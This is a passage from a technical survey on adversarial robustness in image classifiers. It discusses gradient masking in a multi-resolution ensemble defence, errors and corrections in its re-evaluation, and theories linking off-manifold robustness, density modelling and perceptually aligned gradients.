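For *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues trained the defence with its published code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, similar to what Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported for that code. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 11% and 14%, according to the paper's corrected version of February 2025.

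Zhang and colleagues explain that the pictures had seemed convincing because the classifier appeared to rely on the kind of features that earlier robust models had used, and because gradient masking seemed unlikely. Tsipras and colleagues had also thought masking unlikely when they saw their own large-ε images. That inference fails here because Fort and Lakshminarayanan let the changes to their photographs reach 128/255, sixteen times the limit in the robustness test.

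Plots of the loss around an image show how a gradient can be helpful for large changes to the image but useless for small ones. With the randomness switched on, the surface was full of spikes in which a gradient-based search gets stuck. Averaging over many random draws made the surface fairly smooth on a large scale but left small spikes locally. A search that can change the image a lot to turn it into a "cat" can follow the overall slope, while an attack limited to 8/255 has to deal with the small spikes.

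CrossMax hides errors in another way. It gives each class its third-highest score across layers, so the gradient depends on only a few layers and can change abruptly when their ranking changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this as a strength, since the layer that sets the score keeps changing as the attacker tries to raise it. To test whether CrossMax removed errors or only hid them, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a version that used the mean instead, then applied them to CrossMax itself. Robust accuracy was about a third lower than under direct attack. The additional errors were within the threat model, but the direct attack had missed them because CrossMax's gradients did not lead to them.

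Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for masking. They replaced the final step of CrossMax with a mean in a version with light adversarial training, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that masking would have caused a more drastic fall. But a 19-point fall would also be expected if the final step had been hiding errors from the attack, because adversarial training gave this version some real robustness that would remain without that step. They also used the AutoAttack variant meant for randomized models, which contains only two attacks, both gradient-based.

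A test that doesn't depend on human judgment of the images gave a clearer warning. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the retrained network. The attack found one in only 60% of cases.

Research on privacy offers a recent parallel in model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct recognizable faces from a network trained on photographs of people. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* describes a defended network whose gradients clearly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the standard attack recovered the right identity only 10.5% of the time. Changing the attack's loss function and step size raised this to 69.2%, so the gradients had contained useful information that the standard attack used poorly.

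### An error in the re-evaluation

The first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, from November 2024, reported even lower figures of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced them partly to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total perturbation could therefore reach 160/255, and Fort found one example with a clearly visible perturbation of about 83/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their results.

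The correction did not restore the original claim. The bug arises only when an attack starts from an already perturbed image, so it should not have affected the earlier stages of the evaluation, which had reduced robust accuracy to 27.5% and 19.5%. Fort ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers of the network, and reported preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The two sides tested different models, but both corrected figures are far below 48%.

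Fort also questioned whether all the remaining failures should count as failures. In one example, the attack made the model classify a picture of a house as a road, and in another, a picture of the sea as a mountain. Both times, an audience at the Swiss university EPFL chose the same class as the model from a short list. If a perturbation of 8/255 changes what a person sees, the model's new answer is correct, and a benchmark should not count it as an error.

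This is a reasonable objection to the threat model, which merely assumes that such perturbations leave the class unchanged. But two selected images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often that assumption fails. The objection also can't easily explain the low score, because the benchmark makes the same assumption for adversarially trained models, and the best of these still scored 42.7% on CIFAR-100.

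### Earlier cases from the same kind of re-evaluation

The defence in *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) followed a similar course. It deleted random pixels from each image and estimated the missing values from the rest, assuming that photographs have a simple large-scale structure that small perturbations disturb. The network trained on many such reconstructions and classified a new one at test time. Combined with adversarial training, it reached about 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 1,000-step attack, compared with 45.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

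Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the original attacks had not properly accounted for ME-Net's random deletions. When they averaged over the deletions, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35% to 15% for ME-Net without adversarial training, and from 50% to 32% with it. The same type of network had more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had made it easier to attack.

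Tramèr and colleagues then removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the network by itself. To their surprise, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, though they left open whether a stronger attack could reduce it to zero. The network's gradients were "highly interpretable", even though it had never trained on adversarial examples. The version of the reconstruction step they examined had hardly changed the images it received, so the network had in effect learned to classify photographs with missing pixels. Like the noise training that Srinivas and colleagues studied, this training produced readable gradients without averaging at test time.

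In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues tested another defence, which used one adversarially trained detector per class. Maximizing a detector's score produced meaningful pictures of its class. Better attacks reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in the other. Tramèr and colleagues did not expect it to fall much further, citing the defence's interpretability, its simplicity and the small effect of running the attack for longer. But the pictures had been just as meaningful when the published figures were almost 20 points too high. Tramèr and Carlini later re-evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere* with Zhang and Nikolić, and they concluded that interpretability is "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

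### Classifiers that also generate images

Joint energy-based models come closer to a deliberate test, because they learn to generate images as well as classify them. Such a model uses the logits of an ordinary classifier in two ways. The softmax turns them into class probabilities as usual, and their combined size also gives the density of the data:

log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)) + constant

Training raises this density on real images and lowers it on images that the model generates by following its gradient from noise. If robust classifiers generated good images for the same reason that they are robust, one might expect these models to be very robust too.

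Joint energy-based models are only somewhat robust. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports that they withstand PGD attacks better than standard classifiers under both L2 and L∞ limits. Taking more sampling steps during training improved their accuracy on clean images but made them considerably less robust. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Diao and Hong (2025) call their robustness "far inferior" to that of adversarially trained networks and add adversarial examples to the training to close the gap.

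The formula suggests why a model can generate images without being robust. Adding the same function to every logit changes the density but not the class probabilities. Much of the model's information about what photographs look like could therefore be in this shared function, while the differences between the logits, which are all an attacker needs to change, remain sensitive to adversarial noise.

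### A weak link or none

The defence's 14% on CIFAR-100 is better evidence of robustness than its 11% on CIFAR-10, because random answers would score 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10 whatever the attacker did. The 14% means that the defence resists some attacks at 8/255, at least the ones tried so far. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in these studies score close to zero. *Ensemble everything everywhere* and the network inside ME-Net thus both kept a little robustness along with their aligned gradients.

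On CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks at 8/255, both did about as well as the ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues trained with class-mean targets. That ResNet-18 held up much better under L2 attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence might also do better in L2 or at a smaller radius, but they left other norms to future work. If so, that would fit the idea that training on noisy or damaged images produces readable gradients and moderate robustness, but mostly not enough to withstand L∞ attacks at 8/255.

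The network of Chan and colleagues comes closer to fully separating aligned gradients from robustness, because its robust accuracy was almost zero. But the evidence for its alignment is pictures of single gradients, and a network can produce those without being able to turn an image of one class into another.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* shows that image quality can be a misleading way to rank models by robustness. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own comparison, their multi-resolution network produced better images than the adversarially trained network that led the CIFAR-100 ranking. Yet the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was about three times the 14% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the multi-resolution defence.

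Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients need not bring robustness, and they cite Ganz and colleagues in support, although that earlier paper concluded that promoting alignment increases robustness. The two conclusions are compatible, because Ganz and colleagues tested the effect of training for alignment, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether one can infer a trained network's robustness from its aligned gradients. Training for alignment can increase robustness even if some networks with aligned gradients are not robust.

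Inferring robustness from aligned gradients worked well while most networks with aligned gradients came from adversarial training, which produces both properties. Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, have since found that robustness also correlates with a measure of human alignment that doesn't rely on gradients. But a correlation across existing networks is a poor guide to a new defence that obtains its gradients by another method, and people most need evidence about new defences. Ganz and colleagues' own results already included a counterexample. Their transformers trained on template targets had better-looking gradients but almost no resistance to L∞ attacks.

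## Insensitivity off the data manifold as a common cause

In the earlier linear model, the classifier's sensitivity k to directions in which the data do not vary determined both the alignment of the gradient and the distance to the decision boundary. Srinivas and colleagues propose that off-manifold robustness plays a similar role in deep networks. They argue that robust training makes a network less sensitive to changes that move an input off the data manifold, and that its gradients therefore run approximately along the manifold. This lower sensitivity would also deprive attackers of many of the directions they use against ordinary networks.

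### Two descriptions of one property

Some small changes to a natural image x, such as slightly turning a dog's head or dimming the light, produce other natural images, while adding static does not. The directions of the natural changes form the tangent space of the data manifold at x. Any vector splits into a part in this space, labeled "on", and a part perpendicular to it, labeled "off". Let g = g_on + g_off be the gradient of one classifier output f, and let u = u_on + u_off be Gaussian noise.

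Srinivas and colleagues define relative off-manifold robustness by comparing the output's reaction to the perpendicular part of the noise with its reaction to all of the noise:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

They define on-manifold gradient alignment by the perpendicular share of the squared gradient:

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂

They then prove that the two ratios are equal in the limit of small noise. For small u, the change in f is approximately g·u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖² for the full noise and σ²‖g_off‖² for its perpendicular part alone. Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves the gradient ratio.

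The proof works for any subspace of pixel space, even one unrelated to natural images. For small noise, off-manifold robustness and gradients that run along the manifold are two descriptions of one property, so the proof doesn't show that the first causes the second. It still has to be shown that robust training produces this property and that people find such gradients meaningful.

The property affects robustness too, but does not determine it. Write ρ for the common value of the two ratios, and let f be the gap between the two highest logits. If the network is nearly linear around x, the distance to the decision boundary is

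f(x) / ‖g‖ = √(1 − ρ) · f(x) / ‖g_on‖

The last fraction is the distance an attacker would need if restricted to the tangent space. Suppose the manifold has 128 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A gradient in a random direction then has a ρ of about 0.96, and an unrestricted attacker needs to move only 20% as far as a restricted one. If ρ falls to 0.5, the unrestricted attacker needs to move 71% as far. But if the network's output changes very steeply along the manifold, the decision boundary is close even when the gradient is perfectly aligned.

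The equality can also fail for larger noise. The earlier rippled function u·x + 0.05 sin(100 v·x) has ρ₂ = 0.96 at x = u, because its gradient there is mostly perpendicular to the data. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its ρ₁ is only 0.11, because the ripple can barely change the output. Srinivas and colleagues discuss how the manifold's curvature limits the result, but the network's curvature also matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that robust training reduced a normalized measure of network curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, so the equality probably extends to larger noise in robust networks than in ordinary ones.

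### Signal and distractor

A gradient along the data manifold need not be meaningful, since replacing the lawn behind a dog with a beach turns one natural photograph into another without changing the dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image with a binary mask m(x), in which ones mark the signal pixels and zeros mark the distractor. The mask must select as few signal pixels as possible while keeping the distractor's distribution the same for every class. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

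Their second theorem states that the gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, meaning that they run along the data manifold and are zero at the distractor pixels. The proof uses Bayes' rule, with the overall score written as an average over classes:

∇ₓ log p(k | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | k) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ₓ log p(x | j)

If every class score lies in the tangent space, so does this combination of them. The distractor does not depend on the class, so all the class scores are equal at the distractor pixels. Because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, the two terms cancel there.

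The proof needs stronger assumptions than Srinivas and colleagues state. They treat the class scores as tangent to the manifold "by definition", because the data distribution defines the manifold. But a density concentrated around a surface falls off most steeply perpendicular to it, so at a point slightly off the surface, the score mainly points back toward it. The conclusion still holds if all classes share one surface and the same noise around it, because the perpendicular parts of their scores cancel. But if cats and dogs lie on separate surfaces, the ideal gradient may point across the gap between them.

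The distractor must also carry no information about the class once the signal is known, which the definition does not guarantee. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the ambient light, another records only the ambient light, and the class depends on the object's brightness. The ambient light has the same distribution in every class, so the second pixel can be the distractor under the definition. But the ideal classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first, so its gradient with respect to the second pixel is not zero.

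Some datasets have no useful split between signal and the rest of the image. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background, so Srinivas and colleagues treat all of it as signal. In datasets with many varied classes, the background can also help predict the label. They accept that in such cases even an ideal classifier's gradient may highlight the whole image, which would explain little.

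The theorems cover small noise and a perfect classifier. To apply them to human perception and trained networks, Srinivas and colleagues use two hypotheses that they do not prove. The first is that people find gradients meaningful if and only if the gradients lie on the signal manifold. The second is that robust networks are less sensitive to changes that leave the signal manifold than to changes along it.

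### Why a uniform penalty has an uneven effect

Robust training does not know where the manifold is. A penalty on gradient size, for example, treats all directions alike, and so do noise and an L2 attack. Srinivas and colleagues explain how the result can still depend on direction by splitting the penalized loss:

L + λ‖g‖² = (L + λ‖g_on‖²) + λ‖g_off‖²

The network can classify images correctly only if its output changes along the manifold, so reducing g_on eventually raises L. Reducing g_off does not reduce accuracy on data on the manifold.

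The linear model shows the difference. Let the data lie at +10u and −10u with labels +1 and −1, and let the weights be au + kv. With squared error, the penalized loss is

(10a − 1)² + λ(a² + k²)

For any positive λ, the best k is zero and the best a is 10/(100 + λ). The output at 10u is 0.99 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 100. Even a small penalty therefore removes all the sensitivity to static at the optimum, while barely reducing the useful part. Training may stop before it reaches that optimum, however. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies k by 1 − 2ηλ, so a weak penalty may leave much of the initial k in place, and with no penalty k never changes.

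More generally, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) keeps a linear model's weights in the span of the training data, w = Σ αᵢxᵢ, because a component perpendicular to every training image would increase the penalty without changing any prediction on those images. Srinivas and colleagues add that pixels uncorrelated with the label get zero weight, which would confine the weights to the signal. The ambient-light pixel is a counterexample, since it is uncorrelated with the label but gets nonzero weight because it helps correct the other pixel.

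Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that a simple nonlinear network also keeps its initial sensitivity. They trained only the first layer, on data in a linear subspace. The updates never touch the parts of the weights perpendicular to that subspace. If ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular and a fraction q of the hidden units are active at x, then with high probability

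‖g_off‖ ≥ √(qℓ / 2d)

With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions perpendicular, the bound is 0.47 regardless of how long training lasts. Melamed and colleagues also prove that small perpendicular perturbations can change the network's answers, but that theorem requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of hidden units, so in a space of 3,072 dimensions it covers only networks with fewer than ten hidden units. Starting from smaller weights or adding an L2 penalty reduces sensitivity in the perpendicular directions.

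Real data rarely have directions with no variation. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% may still help distinguish the classes. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparibility*, define off-manifold directions as those with low variance and consider data whose classes can't be separated without them. They argue that ordinary gradient descent learns the weights for these directions poorly, which makes the classifier vulnerable. Longer training and second-order optimizers, which correct for differences in scale between directions, made their classifiers more robust without training on adversarial examples. For such data, ignoring the off-manifold directions would discard useful information, and the penalty would no longer separate cleanly into a part that affects accuracy and a part that doesn't.

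The argument is also incomplete for flexible networks. Cross-entropy constrains the outputs at the training images but not the gradients there, so a network could in principle be flat around every training image and change its output steeply between them. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

Pang and colleagues offer another route from adversarial training to aligned gradients. They define a robust error that compares the model's probabilities with the true ones at the perturbed image, and show that adversarial training bounds a version of it. For small ε, under an assumption about the model's errors, this version equals the ordinary error plus

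2ε E‖∇p_true − ∇p_model‖

where p_true and p_model are the probabilities of the most likely class. Reducing this term would make the model's gradient match the true one in both size and direction. But training labels treat the correct class as certain. If p_true is constant at 1 around an image, its gradient is zero and the term becomes a penalty on the size of the model's gradient, which again leaves the question of why the remaining gradient has a meaningful direction.

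### Measurements on trained networks

To test their hypothesis about robust networks, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on gradient size, noisy images, or L2 adversarial training. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They perturbed the images by the same L2 distance in random directions along or perpendicular to this space and measured how much the outputs changed.

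Without robust training, the networks reacted more to perpendicular changes than to changes along the manifold. As robust training got stronger, the reaction to perpendicular changes fell steadily, while the reaction to changes along the manifold stayed about the same at first. Eventually that reaction fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it, as the argument about the penalty predicts. All three methods showed this pattern. The peak in similarity to the score seen with noise training also appeared with the other two methods, at strengths where the networks were still accurate but no longer reacted much to perpendicular changes.

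A model can react less to perpendicular changes even when most of its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. In this test, a perturbation along the manifold is spread over 128 dimensions and a perpendicular one over 2,944. To first order, equal reactions therefore correspond to a ρ of 0.96, the value for a random gradient. For half of the squared gradient to lie along the manifold, the reaction to perpendicular perturbations must fall to about a fifth of the reaction to those along it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites the theory for the claim that greater robustness off the manifold than on it forces gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space. That conclusion requires a small ρ, which a weaker reaction to perpendicular perturbations of the same size does not guarantee.

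In an earlier study, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured ‖g_on‖/‖g‖, which equals √(1 − ρ), on versions of five image datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal scans. For ordinary networks, the value was above the random level on every dataset. The CIFAR-10 result of Srinivas and colleagues would put it below the random level if the networks were linear over the distances tested. The difference may arise because Srinivas and colleagues used larger perturbations, or because Bordt and colleagues trained their classifiers on images that an autoencoder had generated or reconstructed. Both studies found that adversarial training improves alignment with the manifold. Bordt and colleagues also found that good accuracy on new images does not guarantee this alignment, and that it worsens during ordinary training as the network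 fits the labels more closely.

To separate signal from distractor, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" at random above or below each MNIST digit, so that the digit was the signal and the letter the distractor. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared how much the model's outputs changed. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose gradients also looked meaningful.

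This experiment can't distinguish the signal manifold from the data manifold, because the letter always has the same shape and appears in only two positions. Any small change to it therefore moves the image off both manifolds, so a network insensitive only to changes off the data manifold would pass the test. A letter that varied in shape and thickness independently of the digit would be a better distractor, because small changes to it could then stay on the data manifold while being irrelevant to the label.

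The CIFAR-10 experiments have a similar weakness as evidence for a common cause. The networks compared within each method differ in the strength of robust training, which affects many properties at once. A direct test would penalize only g_off, using the estimated tangent space, and check whether alignment and accuracy under attack both improved. Penalizing only g_on would show how much robustness is possible without better alignment.

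### From the manifold to human perception

Some of the evidence that gradients look better when they lie along the manifold does not depend on the score. Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder to generate digits on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space, then split gradients and related saliency maps into tangent and perpendicular parts. The tangent parts showed coherent shapes, and often highlighted where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The perpendicular parts looked like unrelated spots. In a user study that did not mention gradients or manifolds, participants judged the tangent parts more structured.

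But even a random vector becomes a structured picture when projected onto the data manifold's tangent space. Bordt and colleagues point out that such pictures need not explain anything, because many natural changes to an image are irrelevant to the classifier's decision. A gradient may therefore need to lie along the data manifold to be meaningful, but this is not sufficient. This is why Srinivas and colleagues need the signal manifold, which their CIFAR-10 experiments do not measure.

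Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had already tested a version of the manifold explanation with adversarial examples instead of random noise. They estimated each example's distance from the manifold by measuring how far it moved when an image generator encoded and reconstructed it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing photographs, the examples for adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still. They conjectured that adversarial training removes a tilt of the decision boundary along directions in which the data vary little, and reproduced this effect with two-dimensional data.

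The score is a less independent test of the hypothesis about human perception, because it is both a stand-in for human judgment and part of the theory being tested. Srinivas and colleagues chose it partly because they assume that it lies on the same manifold as the ideal classifier's gradient. If that is true, making a network's gradient more tangent should tend to make it more similar to the score, whatever people think of the result. Human judgment did have some influence on the score, since they chose its noise level by how good its pictures looked, before comparing it with any classifier.

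*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested human perception without using gradients. It searched for images that differed greatly from an original but produced the same response in a unit of the network, then asked people to classify them. People recognized the images from robust networks significantly more often than those from standard networks. This supports the idea that robust networks ignore changes that people also ignore, but does not show that these changes are perpendicular to the data manifold.

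Ignoring such changes everywhere would not be human-like. A linear classifier with no sensitivity to static remains just as confident that an image shows a dog however much static is added, while a person soon stops seeing a dog. Off-manifold insensitivity should therefore enlarge the set of images that a network confidently accepts, but Salvatore and colleagues found that this set filled fewer dimensions as robust accuracy rose. Their fixed threshold of 90% confidence may partly explain this, since it is harder for robust networks to reach. These networks are typically only 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly. The insensitivity may also hold only near natural images, which is the only place Srinivas and colleagues measured it.

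### Classifiers as models of the data

A different explanation is that classifiers with aligned gradients have learned something about the density of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, read an ordinary classifier's logits as joint energy-based models do, with each logit as an unnormalized log-density:

p(x, k) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Z

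where Z is a constant. The gradient of zₖ is then the model's own estimate of the class score. On this reading, the gradient looks meaningful if the estimate is close to the true score. But this density includes whatever all the logits share, so a logit's gradient may reveal more about the implied density than about the classifier's decisions.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100 by training a ResNet-18 to improve or damage its implied density. To improve it, they used score matching, which minimizes the average of

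∇²zₖ + ½‖∇zₖ‖²

where ∇² adds up the second derivatives over all pixels. Minimizing this average brings the model's score close to the true score without needing to know the latter. They then generated images by following the logit gradients and checked how often an independent classifier recognized the intended class. The rate was 59.5% for the standard network, 72.8% with score matching, and 16.4% for the network with the deliberately damaged density. It was highest, at 80.1%, for a network with only a penalty on gradient size. The pictures of single gradients also looked better with score matching or the size penalty, and worst with the damaged density.

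The second term of the score-matching formula also penalizes gradient size, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of modelling the density from the effect of shrinking the gradient. The best result came from a network that was not explicitly trained to model the density, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. The later argument about g_on and g_off offers a possible explanation, since a size penalty can remove noise from the gradient without training the network to model how probable an image is.

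Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, apply the density reading to adversarial training. They define two energies, which are low where the implied density is high:

E(x, k) = −zₖ(x) and E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The cross-entropy loss is then E(x, k) − E(x). On CIFAR-10, attacks raised E(x, k) near real images and each training update lowered it again, which over time made E(x, k) low and flat around the data. E(x) showed no consistent trend. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* extends a similar probabilistic interpretation to training without labels.

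Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations. Classifiers trained at noise levels of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255 had almost the same clean accuracy, but only the one trained with the strongest noise generated clearly recognizable images. Zhu and colleagues argue that random noise has to be larger than an attack because it raises the energy less efficiently. Off-manifold robustness can also explain the result, because stronger noise penalizes sensitivity perpendicular to the data manifold more.

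The two explanations predict different gradients for a photograph with a little static. If a logit is a good log-density, its gradient should have a large component perpendicular to the data manifold that points back toward it, so following the gradient should remove the static. If the network is insensitive off the manifold, that component should be small. Following the gradient could then add dog features to the photograph but would leave the static in place.

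Zhu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier generated better images of ships when they lowered E(x, k) alone instead of the full loss. This fits the density reading, because the part of the gradient that removes noise is useful for every class and would largely cancel in the difference E(x, k) − E(x). But they also changed the attack and the training loss to improve E(x, k) directly, which raised the Inception Score of the generated images from 7.50 to 8.80. Ordinary adversarial training therefore seems to leave the implied density far from ideal. Measuring the perpendicular part of the gradient on slightly noisy photographs would test the two predictions directly, but none of these studies did so.

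### An explanation without a data manifold

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, argue that training images are often too few to reveal a continuous manifold. They study networks whose gradients at a training image are all multiples of that image:

∇zₖ(x) = cₖx

If the network is linear around x and has no constant term, any part of the gradient perpendicular to x makes the gradient larger without affecting the output at x. Walker and colleagues prove that, for data they define as sparse, a classifier of this form minimizes the training loss under a limit on the size of its gradients and constant terms. Under a further condition that rules out constant classifiers, it is also as robust as possible in the linear approximation.

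This argument resembles the one for weight decay, but with a single image instead of the whole manifold. The two arguments can be compatible, since moving along the image x changes its overall contrast, which is usually a natural change. Experiments support the dependence on sparse data. On part of MNIST, more data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) made the gradients less like the images. On CIFAR-10, robustly trained networks with greater capacity had gradients more like the images.

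This theory can explain why a single gradient shows the outlines of the photographed object, but not how following a gradient turns a cat into a dog. If the gradients for "cat" and "dog" are both multiples of the same cat photograph, following either one only changes the photograph's contrast. Large-ε synthesis requires gradients that point in different directions for different classes. The signal manifold allows such directions, but the theorems do not show that a robustly trained network will learn them.

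## Robust models whose gradients are not meaningful to people

Kaur and colleagues suggested that aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. An accurate network that withstands strong attacks but whose gradients are not meaningful to people would be a clear counterexample. Several trained networks come close, but most of them are not accurate enough.

### Too much robust training

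Srinivas and colleagues divide the rise and fall of alignment in their experiments into three regimes. Under weak robustness, networks are accurate, but their gradients look like static. In the middle regime, Bayes-aligned robustness, networks are still accurate and their gradients most resemble the score. Under excessive robustness, both accuracy and alignment decline.

The pattern from CIFAR-10 also appeared on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used existing adversarially trained networks, and similarity rose with the strength of that training. They plot the loss of accuracy in the third regime and call it a sharp drop, but don't give a number.

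The linear model suggests why the gradients get worse along with accuracy. Suppose two uncorrelated patterns both help predict the label, and images vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one and 1 along the other. With squared error and a penalty λ‖w‖², the weight on a pattern with standard deviation s is s²/(s² + λ) times its unpenalized value. At λ = 10, this is 91% for the stronger pattern and 9% for the weaker one. In photographs, the patterns with the most variation are broad differences in light and colour. A heavy penalty would keep those and remove the finer detail that makes a dog recognizable.

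In the third regime, "robustness" means only that the network's outputs barely change when the image does. A network that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly stable in this sense, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because robust accuracy counts only correct answers and so can't exceed accuracy on clean images. Output stability is also a poor guide because dividing all the logits by ten increases it without changing any answer.

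Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe what happens near this extreme. When they penalized gradient size too heavily on photographs of house numbers, the networks tended to have the same accuracy with and without an attack, and equal gradients for the log-probabilities of all classes. If those gradients are exactly equal, they must be zero, because the probabilities always add up to one:

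Σ pₖ ∇ₓ log pₖ = Σ ∇ₓpₖ = 0

Such a network ignores its input, at least locally.

A classifier can ignore most of its input and still be accurate and robust. Suppose the task is to tell day from night, and the average brightness is at least 0.6 in every daytime photograph and at most 0.3 in every night-time one. A classifier that checks only whether the average exceeds 0.45 is always right. An L∞ attack of 8/255 can shift the average by only about 0.03, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%. Its gradient has the same value at every pixel, so it looks like a blank picture. A network that is stable because it ignores some information should therefore count as robust unless the class depends on that information.

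Tests with real attacks show the harm of too much regularization more directly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the weight of their gradient-size penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, their transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.6% to 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to about 76%. No other weight they tried gave higher robust accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes optimal classifier has. This is sensible, since a more robust classifier would have to ignore real differences between classes, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how robust the Bayes optimal classifier is.

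### Adversarial training on small datasets

Two groups of adversarially trained networks in the study by Ganz and colleagues had poor gradients. One was the STL networks, whose gradients were only minimally aligned. The more robust of the two had a clean accuracy of 55%, compared with 83% for ordinary training and 75% for training with the score-based target.

This network was fairly stable. The L2 attack left 84% of its correct classifications unchanged. But an L2 perturbation of 0.5 is weaker on these photographs than on CIFAR-10 because they are larger. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by 0.8 steps on a 256-level scale, compared with 2.3 on CIFAR-10.

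The network may have learned too little. Ganz and colleagues trained for 100 passes through each dataset, or about 15,600 weight updates on STL and 78,000 on CIFAR-10. The network may also have memorized its few training images. In both cases, it would have learned little about what the classes look like, so its gradients could show little of it. Comparing its accuracy on training and test images would help to distinguish these explanations.

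Among the weakly trained CIFAR-10 networks of Aggarwal and colleagues, the weakest was about as robust to L∞ attacks of 4/255 as the STL network (34% against 28%), but its gradients were aligned and its clean accuracy was 91%. The datasets and attacks differ, but the large gap in clean accuracy again suggests that readable gradients depend on both how well a network has learned the classes and how robust it is.

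The other group is the vision transformers that Ganz and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. In the large-ε test, these produced better-looking images than an ordinary transformer but worse ones than a transformer trained with the score-based target. Both were less accurate on clean images than the ordinary transformer. Ganz and colleagues take the comparison as further evidence that alignment and robustness go together. Under L∞ attacks, however, the L∞-trained transformer did slightly better than the score-based one, even though its images looked worse.

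Transformers can have aligned gradients after adversarial training. The one that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used for comparison had gradients that followed edges, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 77.2%. It started from a pretrained network and learned from over a million photographs. The poor gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore probably result more from training a transformer from scratch on a small dataset than from transformers themselves.

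This matters for methods that rely on adversarially trained networks for meaningful gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses networks trained on ImageNet, where there is good evidence of alignment. The STL results suggest that a network trained adversarially on a few thousand images may not have meaningful gradients.

### The dispute over penalties on gradient size

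Ganz and colleagues write that earlier work on penalizing gradient size, including that of Ross and Doshi-Velez, neither promotes nor exhibits aligned gradients. If so, the networks trained in that work would be good candidates for robust models without aligned gradients. But the background section of the same paper cites Ross and Doshi-Velez among its sources for aligned gradients.

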